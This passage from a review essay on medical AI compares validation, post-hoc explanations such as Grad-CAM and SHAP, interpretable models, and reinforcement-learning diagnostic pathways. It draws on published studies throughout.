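B: 90 × 4 − 10 = 350

Van Calster and colleagues make the same point with ADNEX. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would not change the AUROC, but the model would then advise against extensive surgery even for women who almost certainly had cancer. They recommend that researchers report calibration and a measure of clinical benefit as well as the AUROC.

Poor calibration also occurs in practice. *First-Trimester Gestational Diabetes Mellitus Risk Prediction with Machine Learning Techniques*, a 2026 study, tested a model that predicts diabetes in pregnancy on 160 women, 23 of whom developed it. The model ranked the women by risk with some success, but the researchers concluded that doctors could not rely on its probabilities without correction.

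### Trials and monitoring

Good calibration does not guarantee that patients will be better off. A doctor may ignore a correct label, or the diagnosis may not lead to a useful treatment. London therefore wants trials that compare the system with usual care and measure outcomes that matter to patients. Professional bodies have asked for similar evidence. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, the European Society for Organ Transplantation's 2026 position paper, describes real-world evidence of better outcomes or decisions as the most convincing basis for trust.

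Such trials are slow and expensive, and their participants often differ from ordinary patients, as Cinà and colleagues point out. They see no need to choose between validation and explanation, since explanations also let developers discard implausible models before a trial begins. This is a good reason for developers to use explanations, but it does not show that a clinician needs one for each label.

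Testing also has to continue after release, because diseases, equipment and patients change. In the 2020 talk, Ghassemi gave the example of a pandemic, when a model may suddenly give wrong predictions because nobody has updated it. According to the University of Washington's *Transparency in medical AI systems is vital, UW researchers say* (2025), recent regulation also aims for continuous monitoring of medical AI in use.

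### One patient and a tested population

The most serious objection is that validation measures how a system performs across a population, while the clinician is treating one patient. In *Lost in digitalization*, Stier (2026) distinguishes a system's proven success for a population from proven success for this patient. Repeated experience can support the claim about the population, but this patient has never been treated on the system's advice before, so any claim that she will benefit is conjecture. Stier thinks this matters little when doctors understand the mechanism at least roughly, but a great deal when they know nothing about it.

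The patient with rheumatoid arthritis illustrates Stier's point. A doctor who knows that inflammation raises ferritin can distrust the reading of 50 even if no study has covered a patient quite like this one, while a doctor with only a validated label would have no warning.

Supporters of validation can answer that studies should cover such patients separately, as Guyatt and colleagues did for people with inflammatory disease. Blackman and Veerapen add that a clinician can compare her patient with the people in the training data without an explanation of the output, as she would with the participants in a drug trial.

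Researchers can also show how uncertain a prediction is for one person. Riley and colleagues describe a hypothetical 54-year-old with a brain injury, for whom a model estimates a 59% risk of death or severe disability within six months, with an interval from 47.7% to 69.3%. Every value in that range is a high risk. An interval from 8% to 89% would give reason to doubt that the model can help this patient. Predictions are less certain for people with rare combinations of characteristics, and Riley and colleagues accept that doctor and patient may then decide not to use the model.

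A 2026 study of coronary artery disease, *Integrating conformal prediction with machine learning for uncertainty-aware risk stratification*, marked each prediction as high or low confidence. About a fifth of the patients were rated low-risk with low confidence. They had substantially more events than the low-risk patients with high confidence, a difference that a doctor who saw only "low risk" would have missed.

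These methods only partly solve the problem. The confidence marks come from the model's performance on other patients, so they too describe a group, though a smaller one. Riley and colleagues' intervals show how much a prediction would vary if the developers had drawn a different sample from the same population, so they can look reassuringly narrow even for a patient from a very different population.

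Stier also argues that drugs are a poor comparison because a drug's mechanism stays the same, while some AI systems keep changing as they receive new data. Last year's validation may then be weak evidence of how this year's version performs. But this is an objection to unmonitored change more than to opacity, since a system that showed its steps could change in the same way and its developers would still have to retest it.

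## Why others would explain the label or use a simpler model

A clinician who trusts a classifier's test results may still want to know why it gave this patient this label. Some developers keep the classifier and add a post-hoc explanation to each label. Others would replace it with an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow its whole calculation. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) gives linear regression and small decision trees as examples.

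### Heat maps

The usual explanation for an image label is a heat map, a colored overlay showing which regions counted most toward the label. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced one of the most widely used methods for making these maps. It works on convolutional neural networks, which detect patterns by sliding small filters over an image. The last filter layer produces coarse grids called feature maps, each recording how strongly one pattern appears in each part of the image.

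Grad-CAM first calculates how much each feature map matters for the label. Let y be the network's score for the label, and Aₖ(i, j) the value of feature map k in row i and column j. The gradient ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j) is the rate at which y changes when that value changes slightly. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over all Z cells of the map:

weightₖ = (1/Z) × Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

It then adds the maps together, each multiplied by its weight, and sets negative totals to zero:

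heat(i, j) = max(0, Σ weightₖ × Aₖ(i, j))

Suppose there are only two feature maps, with weights of 0.5 and −0.2. A cell with values of 4 and 3 gets a heat of 2 − 0.6 = 1.4. A cell with values of 1 and 5 gets 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, which becomes 0 because the map is meant to show only evidence for the label. The software then stretches the grid over the image. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe, the grid is 14 by 14, so a whole chest X-ray would have 196 cells.

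A Grad-CAM map shows the clinician roughly where in the image the model found its evidence. If the label is a collapsed lung and the map highlights the chest drain that a doctor has already put in to treat it, she has good reason to doubt that the model detects untreated cases. But the interpretability gap that Ghassemi and her co-authors criticize remains. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows a photograph of a dog for which the "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" maps look essentially the same. Those maps came from a different method, and Grad-CAM is better at distinguishing between labels. In Selvaraju and colleagues' photograph of a cat and a dog, the "cat" map covers only the cat. But even that map does not show whether the network responded to the ears or the stripes.

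### Shapley scores

The usual way to explain a model's output from health record values is to give each input a score. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, which calculates these scores using a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. SHAP applies the rule to divide the difference between the model's output for this patient and its average output among the patient's findings.

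Take the woman with anemia and a classifier that uses only her MCV and her ferritin. The outputs below are illustrations:

| Findings included | Probability of iron deficiency |
|---|---|
| None | 31% |
| MCV of 72 | 60% |
| Ferritin of 8 | 90% |
| Both | 94% |

If the MCV goes in first, it adds 29 points and ferritin then adds 34. If ferritin goes in first, it adds 59 points and the MCV adds only 4. SHAP averages the two orders, which gives ferritin 46.5 points and the MCV 16.5. These add up to the 63 points between 31% and 94%.

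The general formula does the same for any number of findings, n:

scoreᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of findings that leaves out finding i. |S| is the number of findings in the set, and f(S) is the model's output when only those findings are included. With two findings, both weights in the sum are 1/2. With 30 findings, each score requires a sum over more than 500 million sets, so software usually approximates it. For a linear model with independent inputs, an input's score is its weight in the model multiplied by the difference between the patient's value and the average value.

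Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of scores, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The scores must add up to the output, a missing finding must score zero, and a finding's score must not fall if the model changes so that the finding contributes more.

The clinician learns which findings raised the probability and by how much. If a prescription for iron tablets had the top score, she would know that the label partly reflected an earlier doctor's opinion. But because the scores are averages, the MCV gets 16.5 points although it adds only 4 once ferritin is known, and the smaller number is what matters for deciding whether a further test is worthwhile. The scores also don't show what the output would have been with a ferritin of 50.

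The scores can be misleading because of a shortcut. To estimate the model's output without a finding, software often substitutes values from other patients, as if the findings were independent. It may combine this woman's hemoglobin of 9.4 with a hematocrit (the share of blood made up of red cells) of 45%. Hemoglobin and hematocrit rise and fall together, so hardly any real patient has that combination, yet the model's output for it affects her scores.

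### Similar cases and named concepts

Software can also explain a label by showing similar patients. A neural network turns each image into a long list of numbers before it produces a label. If developers store these lists for past patients with confirmed diagnoses, the software can find the patients whose numbers are closest to the new patient's. A dermatologist, for example, would see the new photograph next to photographs of five earlier lesions and their biopsy results.

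She can then judge whether the lesions look alike, but she can't see why the software matched them. It might have done so because the same camera took all the photographs. The retrieved cases may also have had no effect on the label, which the network usually calculates separately.

Another approach explains the label in terms that clinicians already know, such as "irregular border" for a skin lesion. Researchers collect images with and without irregular borders and find the direction in the network's internal numbers that separates the two groups. They then measure how much the melanoma score rises along that direction. The clinician learns that the label is sensitive to irregular borders, but not how much else affects it.

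Developers can also build the concepts into the model. The network first estimates each concept and then calculates the label from those estimates alone. If it classifies a border as irregular but the dermatologist sees a smooth one, she can correct the estimate, and the network recalculates the label. She still can't see how the network recognizes a border, and people have to choose and label the concepts in advance.

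### Are the explanations any good?

*Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review of Grad-CAM and related methods, points out that a heat map can cover the right object even when the network relied on the background. Conversely, an accurate map may highlight something irrelevant because the network used a shortcut. Researchers therefore need to test agreement with doctors separately from faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the output.

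Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, devised two simple tests of whether a saliency map is faithful to the network. In the first, they replaced a trained network's learned settings with random ones, layer by layer, and checked whether the map changed, as it should if it reflects what the network has learned. In the second, they trained a network on shuffled labels, so that it could only memorize them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

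When Adebayo and colleagues randomized parts of a network, Grad-CAM and plain gradient maps changed as they should. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM produced almost the same maps however much of the network was random, and those maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any training. With Integrated Gradients, the shape of a bird was still visible after several layers had been randomized, so a person looking at the map could easily have missed that anything was wrong.

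*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) partly rebuts *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, arguing that the results of the randomization test depend on the task. Guided Backpropagation passed the test on images built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label. Failing the original test is therefore weaker evidence against a method than it first seemed, and passing it is only weak evidence in a method's favor, since it shows only that the map depends on the network in some way.

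Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared heat maps from seven methods with two radiologists' outlines of ten kinds of findings on chest X-rays. Three other radiologists also outlined the findings to show how closely experts agree. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but its overlap with the first two radiologists' outlines was on average 27% worse than that of the other three radiologists, and its hottest point fell inside the outlines 29% less often.

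The average hides large differences between findings. For lung lesions, Grad-CAM's overlap was 76% worse than the radiologists', but for consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung, it was 56% better. The network was excellent at recognizing support devices such as tubes, with an AUROC of 0.969, yet the maps for them overlapped with the outlines by only 16%. Saporta and colleagues could not tell whether the maps misrepresented what the network used or the network used the wrong region, because a test of agreement with doctors can't distinguish between the two.

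### Explanations that disagree with each other

Methods that explain the same label should presumably point to the same evidence. Costa da Silva (2026) checked this in *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology*, using microscope images of lymph nodes from women with breast cancer. The study trained three networks to detect tumor tissue and applied five explanation methods to each. Two of these were versions of LIME, which hides parts of an image at random and fits a simple linear model to the resulting changes in the network's output.

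Costa da Silva measured how much the maps overlapped with pathologists' outlines on 2,847 images. The study measured faithfulness by masking the pixels a method ranked as most important, step by step, and recording how far the network's tumor probability fell. A larger fall means the method had found pixels the network relied on.

| Method | Overlap with pathologists (best network) | Average fall in probability | Seconds per image |
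|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| LIME, averaged | 0.49 | 0.53 | 31.7 |
| SHAP | 0.46 | 0.61 | 14.2 |
| LIME, square grid | 0.44 | 0.49 | 8.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.04 |

Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM, agreed most closely with the pathologists, while SHAP was the most faithful to the networks. A hospital that chose the map its pathologists preferred would therefore not get the one that best reflects the model.

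The areas highlighted by different methods also overlapped only partly. Costa da Silva scored the overlap between pairs of methods from 0 (none) to 1 (identical). The scores ranged from 0.52, for Grad-CAM and the square-grid version of LIME, to 0.71, for Grad-CAM++ and averaged LIME. If two highlighted areas are the same size, a score of 0.52 means that about half of each lies outside the other. Costa da Silva takes the higher scores as a sign that the maps show features the networks really used, and suggests giving pathologists the regions that several methods highlight. That seems a reasonable way to screen out quirks of one method, but several methods can also highlight the same region because they share a weakness, such as a tendency to highlight whatever stands out.

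The study measured overlap only on tumor images that the networks had classified correctly, and all the images came from two Dutch hospitals. Other work has found similar disagreement outside pathology. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites a comparison on four real-world datasets in which SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients frequently contradicted each other.

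Explanations may also be least reliable when clinicians most need them. *Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations* (2026) tested a model that flags at-risk heartbeats in electrocardiograms from an epilepsy cohort. With one explanation method, the median faithfulness score was 0.70 for at-risk beats that the model flagged and −0.09 for those it missed. This may be partly because the scores closely tracked the model's predicted probability, and the map has little to highlight when the model finds little evidence of risk. Even so, the explanation would not help a doctor notice an at-risk beat that the model had missed.

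There is no settled way to test explanations. In *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* (2024), a random mask scored higher than Grad-CAM on one measure for chest X-rays (0.683 against 0.594), although Grad-CAM's maps looked better focused. The researchers concluded that people should use the measure with caution.

Many developers check the maps only by looking at them. *ViTCNN*, a 2026 study of cervical and breast images, had an expert check a subset of the explanations and concluded that the model relied on clinically meaningful regions. Adebayo and colleagues' randomized networks show why that conclusion does not follow. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, a 2026 review, found that 5 of 14 studies had judged their explanations only by whether they looked plausible. Two had tested them on outside data, and none had tested their effect on the doctors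 who read the images. Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues write in *Beyond Attention Heatmaps* (2026) that the validity of the heat maps pathologists see over whole slides "has barely been investigated".

### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

Rudin thinks better explanation methods would not solve the problem. If an explanation matched everything the original model computes, it would be the same as the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation simpler than the model must therefore be wrong for some patients. In Rudin's example, explanations agree with the model 90% of the time. The user doesn't know which 10% of the explanations are wrong, so she can't fully trust any of them.

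An explanation can also reproduce a classifier's labels and still give the wrong reasons. Suppose a classifier uses hemoglobin, and someone explains it with a simple rule based on hematocrit. The rule would predict nearly all the labels correctly because the two values move together, but the classifier never used hematocrit. SHAP avoids part of this problem because its scores, if calculated exactly, add up to the classifier's output for each patient. However, many different calculations could produce the same total.

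An interpretable model's explanation is the calculation it uses to reach its result. Rudin adds that this helps a clinician who knows something that is not in the data. If the woman with anemia gave blood last week and a points score has no entry for blood donation, the clinician can see that the donation has to be allowed for separately. With an opaque model, the clinician would not know whether the model had already accounted for the donation through the patient's lower hemoglobin.

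Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate, at least for data in which each column already has a meaning, as in a table of laboratory results. On such data, she reports, complex and simple models often perform about equally well. She argues that a limited dataset usually allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy, and that if this set of models is large, it probably includes a simple one. This is a conjecture about most datasets, so developers still have to check whether it holds for theirs.

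Finding the simple model can be hard. One approach is to search for the set of rules that minimizes

share of patients misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, the search adds a rule only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. There are so many possible rule sets that Rudin's group had to develop special algorithms to search them. Rudin accepts that interpretable models take more computing and expert time, but thinks this extra effort is small next to the harm a flawed model can do in a high-stakes decision. She suggests that governments could ban opaque models for some decisions wherever an interpretable one performs equally well.

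### The asthma rule

The pneumonia example that London discusses comes from a 1990s project to predict which patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple weighted sum of the patient's findings.

The team also trained a model made of readable rules. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, it learned that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but thought the pattern in the data was probably real. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that patients with asthma usually received intensive care, which worked so well that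 they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that lowered these patients' risk.

The team assumed the neural networks had picked up the same pattern because they had learned from the same data. The team could have corrected for asthma, for example by removing it from the inputs, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else was wrong. Pregnant women, for instance, might also get aggressive treatment and look safer than they are. The team chose logistic regression instead, where they could change the weight for asthma by hand.

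Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the data with a more flexible model that people can still read. It gives each finding its own curve, adds the points from all the curves and a few pairs of findings, and converts the total into a probability:

log odds of death = baseline + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

The baseline is about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% risk. A temperature above 41.5°C adds at least one point. For an otherwise average patient, the total is then −1.2 or higher, a risk of at least 23%.

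The curve for asthma went down, as the old rule had. Caruana and colleagues could set it to zero or redraw it so that asthma raised the risk. They also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain seemed to lower the risk, probably for the same reason, and nobody had noticed this in the 1990s. The readable model also had the highest AUROC on pneumonia and nearly the highest on a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days:

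| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost (many small trees) | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Caruana and colleagues' model | 0.858 | 0.783 |

Testing on held-out patients would not have exposed the asthma problem, because those with asthma had received the same intensive care. London replies that the prediction was right and only its use was wrong, and Caruana largely accepts this. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2022) says the original model is good for health insurers but needs repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment. The remaining disagreement is about how anyone would notice the problem. A validation study designed for the right task might have caught it, but the study would have had to withhold intensive care from some patients with asthma, which would be unethical.

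Readability helped here because the rule was surprising. Doctors would probably miss a wrong pattern that matched their expectations. Post-hoc explanations might also have exposed the rule, since SHAP scores for many patients would have shown asthma lowering the predicted risk. Rudin herself says an explanation method would have been enough to catch another network, which relied on the word "portable" printed on chest X-rays. The clearer advantage of the readable model is that the team could correct it directly.

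A model's size also makes it harder to read. The model for hospital readmission has more than 4,000 terms, so Caruana and colleagues showed only the six most important for each of three patients. A clinician would see a ranked list much like the one from SHAP, but these scores are the actual numbers the model adds up.

### Images and text

The argument for simple models is weakest on images, where a short list of rules about pixels would be useless. Early attempts to make image networks easier to interpret lost accuracy. Before Grad-CAM, researchers could get a similar map by removing some of a network's layers and retraining it. In Selvaraju and colleagues' comparison, this raised the share of misclassified photographs from 30.4% to 33.4%. Grad-CAM became attractive partly because it doesn't require changing or retraining the network.

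Rudin replies by changing what "interpretable" means for images. Her group built networks that learn typical parts of each class, such as the head of a particular sparrow. To classify a new photograph, the network measures how closely parts of the photograph resemble these prototypes and adds up the similarities. The network therefore reasons from similar cases, and those cases determine the label. She reports that these networks were about as accurate as the opaque ones they were derived from.

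*MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2026) divides a chest X-ray into 64 squares, runs the same network on each square separately and averages the results, so each square's contribution to the label is known exactly. The model's AUROC was 0.907, against 0.908 for the same kind of network applied to the whole image. The point with the strongest contribution fell inside the radiologists' outline 48.5% of the time, compared with 37.6% for Grad-CAM on the whole-image network.

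That is good evidence that a more transparent design need not reduce accuracy on chest X-rays. But the design is only partly interpretable by Rudin's standard, because a neural network still judges each square in a way nobody can follow. The clinician therefore learns exactly where the evidence was, but not what the evidence was. Costa da Silva also points out that prototype networks need a new design and retraining, which is a problem for hospitals that already use a certified model.

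For text, advocates of simpler models usually suggest turning documents into meaningful columns first. Caruana and colleagues' data on hospital readmissions included summaries of doctors' notes, and Rudin's work on New York's electrical grid drew on free-text repair tickets. This works when developers know in advance what to extract, but it doesn't give them a readable substitute for a large language model, which can answer unanticipated questions about a note. Language models can write out reasons for their answers, but those reasons are also generated text, so a clinician can't assume that they describe how the model reached its answer.

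## Can a pathway learned from patient records match a label classifier?

A classifier learns from the records of past patients with a known diagnosis. Muyama and colleagues train a model on the same kind of records, but theirs works through tests one at a time, so it builds the pathway before it gives a diagnosis. They first tried this on anemia, in *Extracting Diagnosis Pathways from Electronic Health Records using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Muyama, Neuraz and Coulet, 2023), and later added lupus and real hospital patients. Clinicians still need to know how much accuracy this step-by-step approach loses.

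### Learning to order tests

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it act and scoring the results. Here each training round replays the record of one past patient. The model starts with no information about the patient and retrieves one value at a time from the record until it gives a diagnosis. The results are already on file, so nobody needs a new blood test.

The state is a list of the results the model has so far, with one place for each feature and −1 for any result it has not requested. Suppose the features for the woman with anemia are hemoglobin, MCV, ferritin, folate and vitamin B12. After the model requests the first two, her state is (9.4, 72, −1, −1, −1).

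At each step, the agent either requests a feature or ends the round by naming a diagnosis. A correct diagnosis earns a reward of +1 and a wrong one −1. Requesting the same feature twice also ends the round with a reward of −1. Any other request earns a reward of 0 or a small penalty, depending on the experiment.

Q-learning is a way of finding the actions that earn the most. For every state s and action a, it estimates Q(s, a), the total reward the model can expect if it takes that action and chooses as well as possible afterwards. After each action it corrects the estimate:

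new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × [ r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there. The bracketed term is the difference between the new estimate and the old one, and α sets how much of that difference each update corrects. The discount γ, which Muyama and colleagues set to 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less.

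Take the woman's state after two results, and suppose the estimate for requesting ferritin is 0.20. The request costs 1/22, or about 0.045. The result is 8, and in the new state the best action is to name iron deficiency, with an estimate of 0.90. With α at 0.5 and no discount, the estimate for requesting ferritin rises to

0.20 + 0.5 × (−0.045 + 0.90 − 0.20) = 0.53

Over many rounds, the reward for a correct diagnosis spreads back to the tests that made it possible, including tests such as MCV that are useful mainly for choosing the next test.

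Laboratory values are continuous, so no table could hold every possible state. A neural network therefore estimates the Q-values, which makes the method a deep Q-network. Over ten training runs on synthetic anemia patients, the basic version's accuracy varied widely, averaging 89.3% with a standard deviation of almost 15 points. The best version averaged 96.6% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. It separately estimates how good a state is and how much each action adds, and it replays some stored steps more often than others. Muyama and colleagues think the replay helps because it favors steps that earned a reward or penalty, which are mostly diagnoses.

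The network receives only the results of the tests it selects, so the diagnosis is based on no patient data beyond the tests in the pathway. The pathway does not show why the network selects one test before another, such as ferritin before folate.

### What a test has to be worth

The charge determines when the model stops. If the model has a probability p of naming the right diagnosis, its expected reward for doing so is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. A test that raises p by some amount therefore raises the expected reward by twice that amount. With 11 features and a charge of 1/22 per request, as in the hospital study described below, a test pays, ignoring discounting, if

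2 × (rise in p) > 1/22

which means a rise of more than 1/44, or about 2.3 percentage points.

Ferritin easily meets this criterion for the woman. Suppose the model only has to say whether she is iron deficient, and starts from the 31% probability in Guyatt and colleagues' review. Without ferritin, its best guess is "not deficient", which is right 69% of the time. With a ferritin result and the gastroenterologists' cut-off of 45, it would be right about 90% of the time, a gain of 21 points. After her result of 8, no further test is worth ordering, because none in the review could change the answer.

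This resembles Pauker and Kassirer's rule that a test is worth doing only if it can change the decision. But their thresholds depend on the harm of each mistake, and here every mistake carries the same penalty. Missing aplastic anemia, in which the bone marrow stops making enough blood cells, is penalized no more than confusing two mild conditions. A hospital could set different penalties, but someone would have to choose the numbers.

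The idea of penalizing a model for the information it uses comes from earlier work on classification with costly features. In *Classification with Costly Features using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Janisch, Pevný and Lisý (2017) scored their model 0 for a correct label and −1 for a wrong one, then subtracted λ times the cost of each feature it used. With a larger λ, the model used fewer features and was less accurate. They tested it on eight public datasets, including handwritten digits, forest types and wines, but none contained hospital records. It outperformed two algorithms designed for the problem over most cost ranges.

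Janisch and colleagues also let the model hand a case over to an ordinary classifier, which required all the features the model had not yet requested. On a physics dataset with 50 features, the model settled 40% of cases with fewer than 15 features, almost always without the classifier. It handed over about 19% of the rest. A hospital could similarly use short pathways for straightforward patients and run a full set of tests to label the others. But on one forest dataset, the classifier had nearly memorized the training examples, so the model relied on it too much and did worse than it would have alone.

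### Patients generated from a decision tree

For the first experiments, Muyama and colleagues generated 70,000 synthetic patients with 17 features. They drew most values at random from ranges in the medical literature and assigned diagnoses with a decision tree based on guidelines. They included five irrelevant features, such as cholesterol and copper, to test whether these would affect the model's diagnoses. They also deleted some values, which produced an "inconclusive" category. For lupus, they also used synthetic patients and assigned diagnoses with the points score.

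| Model | Accuracy, anemia | Accuracy, lupus | Average steps (anemia, lupus) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 99.96% | 99.42% | uses all features |
| Random forest | 99.90% | 99.38% | uses all features |
| Neural network classifier | 97.97% | 99.92% | uses all features |
| Pathway model, most accurate | 96.64% | 98.81% | 4.6, 22.1 |
| Pathway model, shorter for lupus | 96.33% | 98.39% | 4.8, 14.4 |

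The pathway models come within a few points of the classifiers and, for anemia, use far fewer features. The guideline tree that produced the labels needs 4.0 steps on average, counting the diagnosis itself as a step. The learned pathways are therefore only slightly longer than necessary, even though the anemia experiment did not penalize requests.

The decision tree's 99.96% is not a fair standard, because the tree had to rediscover another tree that had labeled the data, which is about the easiest task for a decision tree. But a trained decision tree also shows its steps, so if real records were this clean, a clinician could have a nearly perfect pathway without reinforcement learning.

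The case for the more complicated method therefore depends on messy data. Muyama and colleagues added errors to the training records and deleted values from them. With the error level fixed at 0.2 and more values missing at each step, the pathway models held up better than any classifier on anemia, and the decision tree was among the worst. On lupus, the pathway models came slightly behind the neural network classifier and ahead of the rest. However, Muyama and colleagues did not add errors or gaps to the test records, so the experiment shows that the method can learn from poor records but not whether it can diagnose a patient whose own record is poor.

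Most of the mistakes in diagnosing anemia were harmless. In one typical run, all the misdiagnosed patients had values close to a threshold. The men whom the model wrongly classed as not anemic had an average hemoglobin of 12.98, just below the threshold of 13. Muyama and colleagues point out that doctors don't usually diagnose anemia when hemoglobin is only slightly below normal.

### Shorter pathways for lupus

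For lupus, the penalty for requesting a finding is 1/(λ × c), where c is the finding's weight, so a lower weight means a higher penalty. Suppose, for example, that λ is 9, fever has a weight of 4 and a kidney biopsy has a weight of 1. The penalty for asking about fever is then 1/36, and asking is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a correct diagnosis by at least 1.4 percentage points. The penalty for the biopsy is 1/9, so it has to raise that chance by at least 5.6 points.

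Muyama and colleagues also chose between saved versions of each model in two ways, by accuracy alone and by a weighted average of accuracy (90%) and a score that favoured less testing (10%). Using the weighted average shortened the pathways from 14.4 steps to 9.6 and lowered accuracy from 98.4% to 96.4%. For every 100 patients, that is about 480 fewer steps and two more wrong diagnoses. The trade-off may be worthwhile if the skipped steps are biopsies, but not if they are questions about fever.

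The penalty for each check probably also explains the earlier mistake, in which the model went from positive antinuclear antibodies to positive anti-dsDNA and then straight to lupus. If most training patients with both antibodies had lupus, each further check would have improved the chance of a correct diagnosis too little to offset its penalty. The model was maximizing its average reward and had never been given the ten-point rule.

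Another common pathway among the misdiagnosed patients had 23 steps. It left out only biopsy-confirmed kidney disease, which had the highest charge, and acute pericarditis (inflammation of the sac around the heart), which was the rarest finding in the data.

### Patients from a Paris hospital

Muyama, Lu and colleagues then tried the method on the records of 1,127 patients from a Paris hospital:

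| Model | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pathway model | 77.2% | 63.5 |
| Random forest | 86.8% | 57.3 |

The pathways averaged 3.2 steps. The accuracy figures imply a test set of 114 patients, of whom the pathway model diagnosed 88 correctly and the random forest 99. Treating the two results as independent samples gives a rough 95% interval of zero to about 20 percentage points for the difference in accuracy. The forest was probably more accurate, but it is hard to know by how much.

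The macro F1 score gives the opposite ranking. The F1 score for one diagnosis combines precision (the share of patients given that diagnosis who have it) with recall (the share of patients with the diagnosis who are given it). Macro F1 is the unweighted average across all diagnoses, so a rare disease counts as much as a common one. Suppose 90 of 100 patients have disease A and 10 have disease B. A model that always predicts A is 90% accurate, but its F1 for B is zero and its macro F1 is 47. A model that correctly diagnoses 80 of the A patients and 8 of the B patients is 88% accurate, but its macro F1 is 75.

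So the pathway model was probably better than the forest at some of the less common diagnoses and worse at the common ones. That would fit the aim of Muyama and colleagues, who hope to help patients whom guidelines serve badly. But the pathway model's 6.2-point lead in macro F1 is fragile too. If one of eight diagnoses has only three patients in the test set, getting two of them right instead of one can raise the macro F1 by almost four points.

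The model called some patients with sickle cell disease, an inherited disorder that deforms the red cells, "inconclusive" because their records held no ferritin result. Their doctors may well have had no reason to order the test, having already identified the disease in another way. The accuracy figure counts these cases as errors like any other. Because the pathway shows its steps, a clinician can see that it stopped at a missing ferritin result and order the test, or ignore the output if she already knows the patient has sickle cell disease.

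### Larger records and the price of tests

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cost-Effective Medical Diagnosis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2023) had much more data and came closer to matching the classifiers. Their model orders panels of blood tests, each with an estimated price, and then answers yes or no. Its three tasks were detecting low ferritin from other tests in 43,472 patients, predicting acute kidney injury in 23,950 intensive care stays, and predicting death among 5,783 patients with sepsis. The table compares the model with the full-data classifier that had the best F1 score on each task.

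| Task | Full-data classifier: F1, AUROC, cost | Yu and colleagues' model: F1, AUROC, cost |
|---|---|---|
| Low ferritin | 0.627, 0.941, $290 | 0.624, 0.928, $62 |
| Kidney injury | 0.494, 0.802, $591 | 0.495, 0.795, $97 |
| Death from sepsis | 0.517, 0.845, $591 | 0.562, 0.845, $90 |

Choosing tests one by one gave equal or nearly equal performance at a fifth of the cost or less, but much of the saving comes from omitting one expensive panel. In the two intensive care tasks, the arterial blood gas panel accounts for $473 of the $591 cost, so leaving it out saves 80%. Yu and colleagues also tested a classifier that always used the same two cheap panels, for $92. On kidney injury it reached an F1 score of 0.491 and an AUROC of 0.792, and adapting the tests to the patient added almost nothing. Adapting them helped more with low ferritin, where the classifier with two fixed panels reached only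 0.571.

Yu and colleagues also ran Janisch's method on their data. Its AUROCs were 0.510 for kidney injury and 0.503 for death from sepsis, hardly better than guessing, so a method that does well on data about forests and handwritten digits may still fail on patient data. They suspect that training becomes unstable when few patients have the disease and one network both chooses the tests and learns the rewards. Their own model uses separate networks.

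Yu and colleagues' results are evidence about accuracy and cost but not about pathways. Muyama and colleagues object that the study did not show which action the model took at each step, so nobody can judge whether its sequences of actions made medical sense. Yu and colleagues do report that the model often relied on clinically sensible tests. For low ferritin, for example, it relied on transferrin saturation, which measures the iron carried in the blood.

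### What newer methods have added

Several groups have since proposed other ways to choose tests, but these methods are difficult to compare. According to *AFABench* (2025), which set up the first common benchmark, researchers had mostly tested each method in isolation, on different datasets and with different costs. Some datasets also seem too easy to show how well a method chooses a sequence of tests. In *Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection* (2025), a system based on a language model needed only one or two tests per patient on a kidney dataset, so there was probably little sequence to learn.

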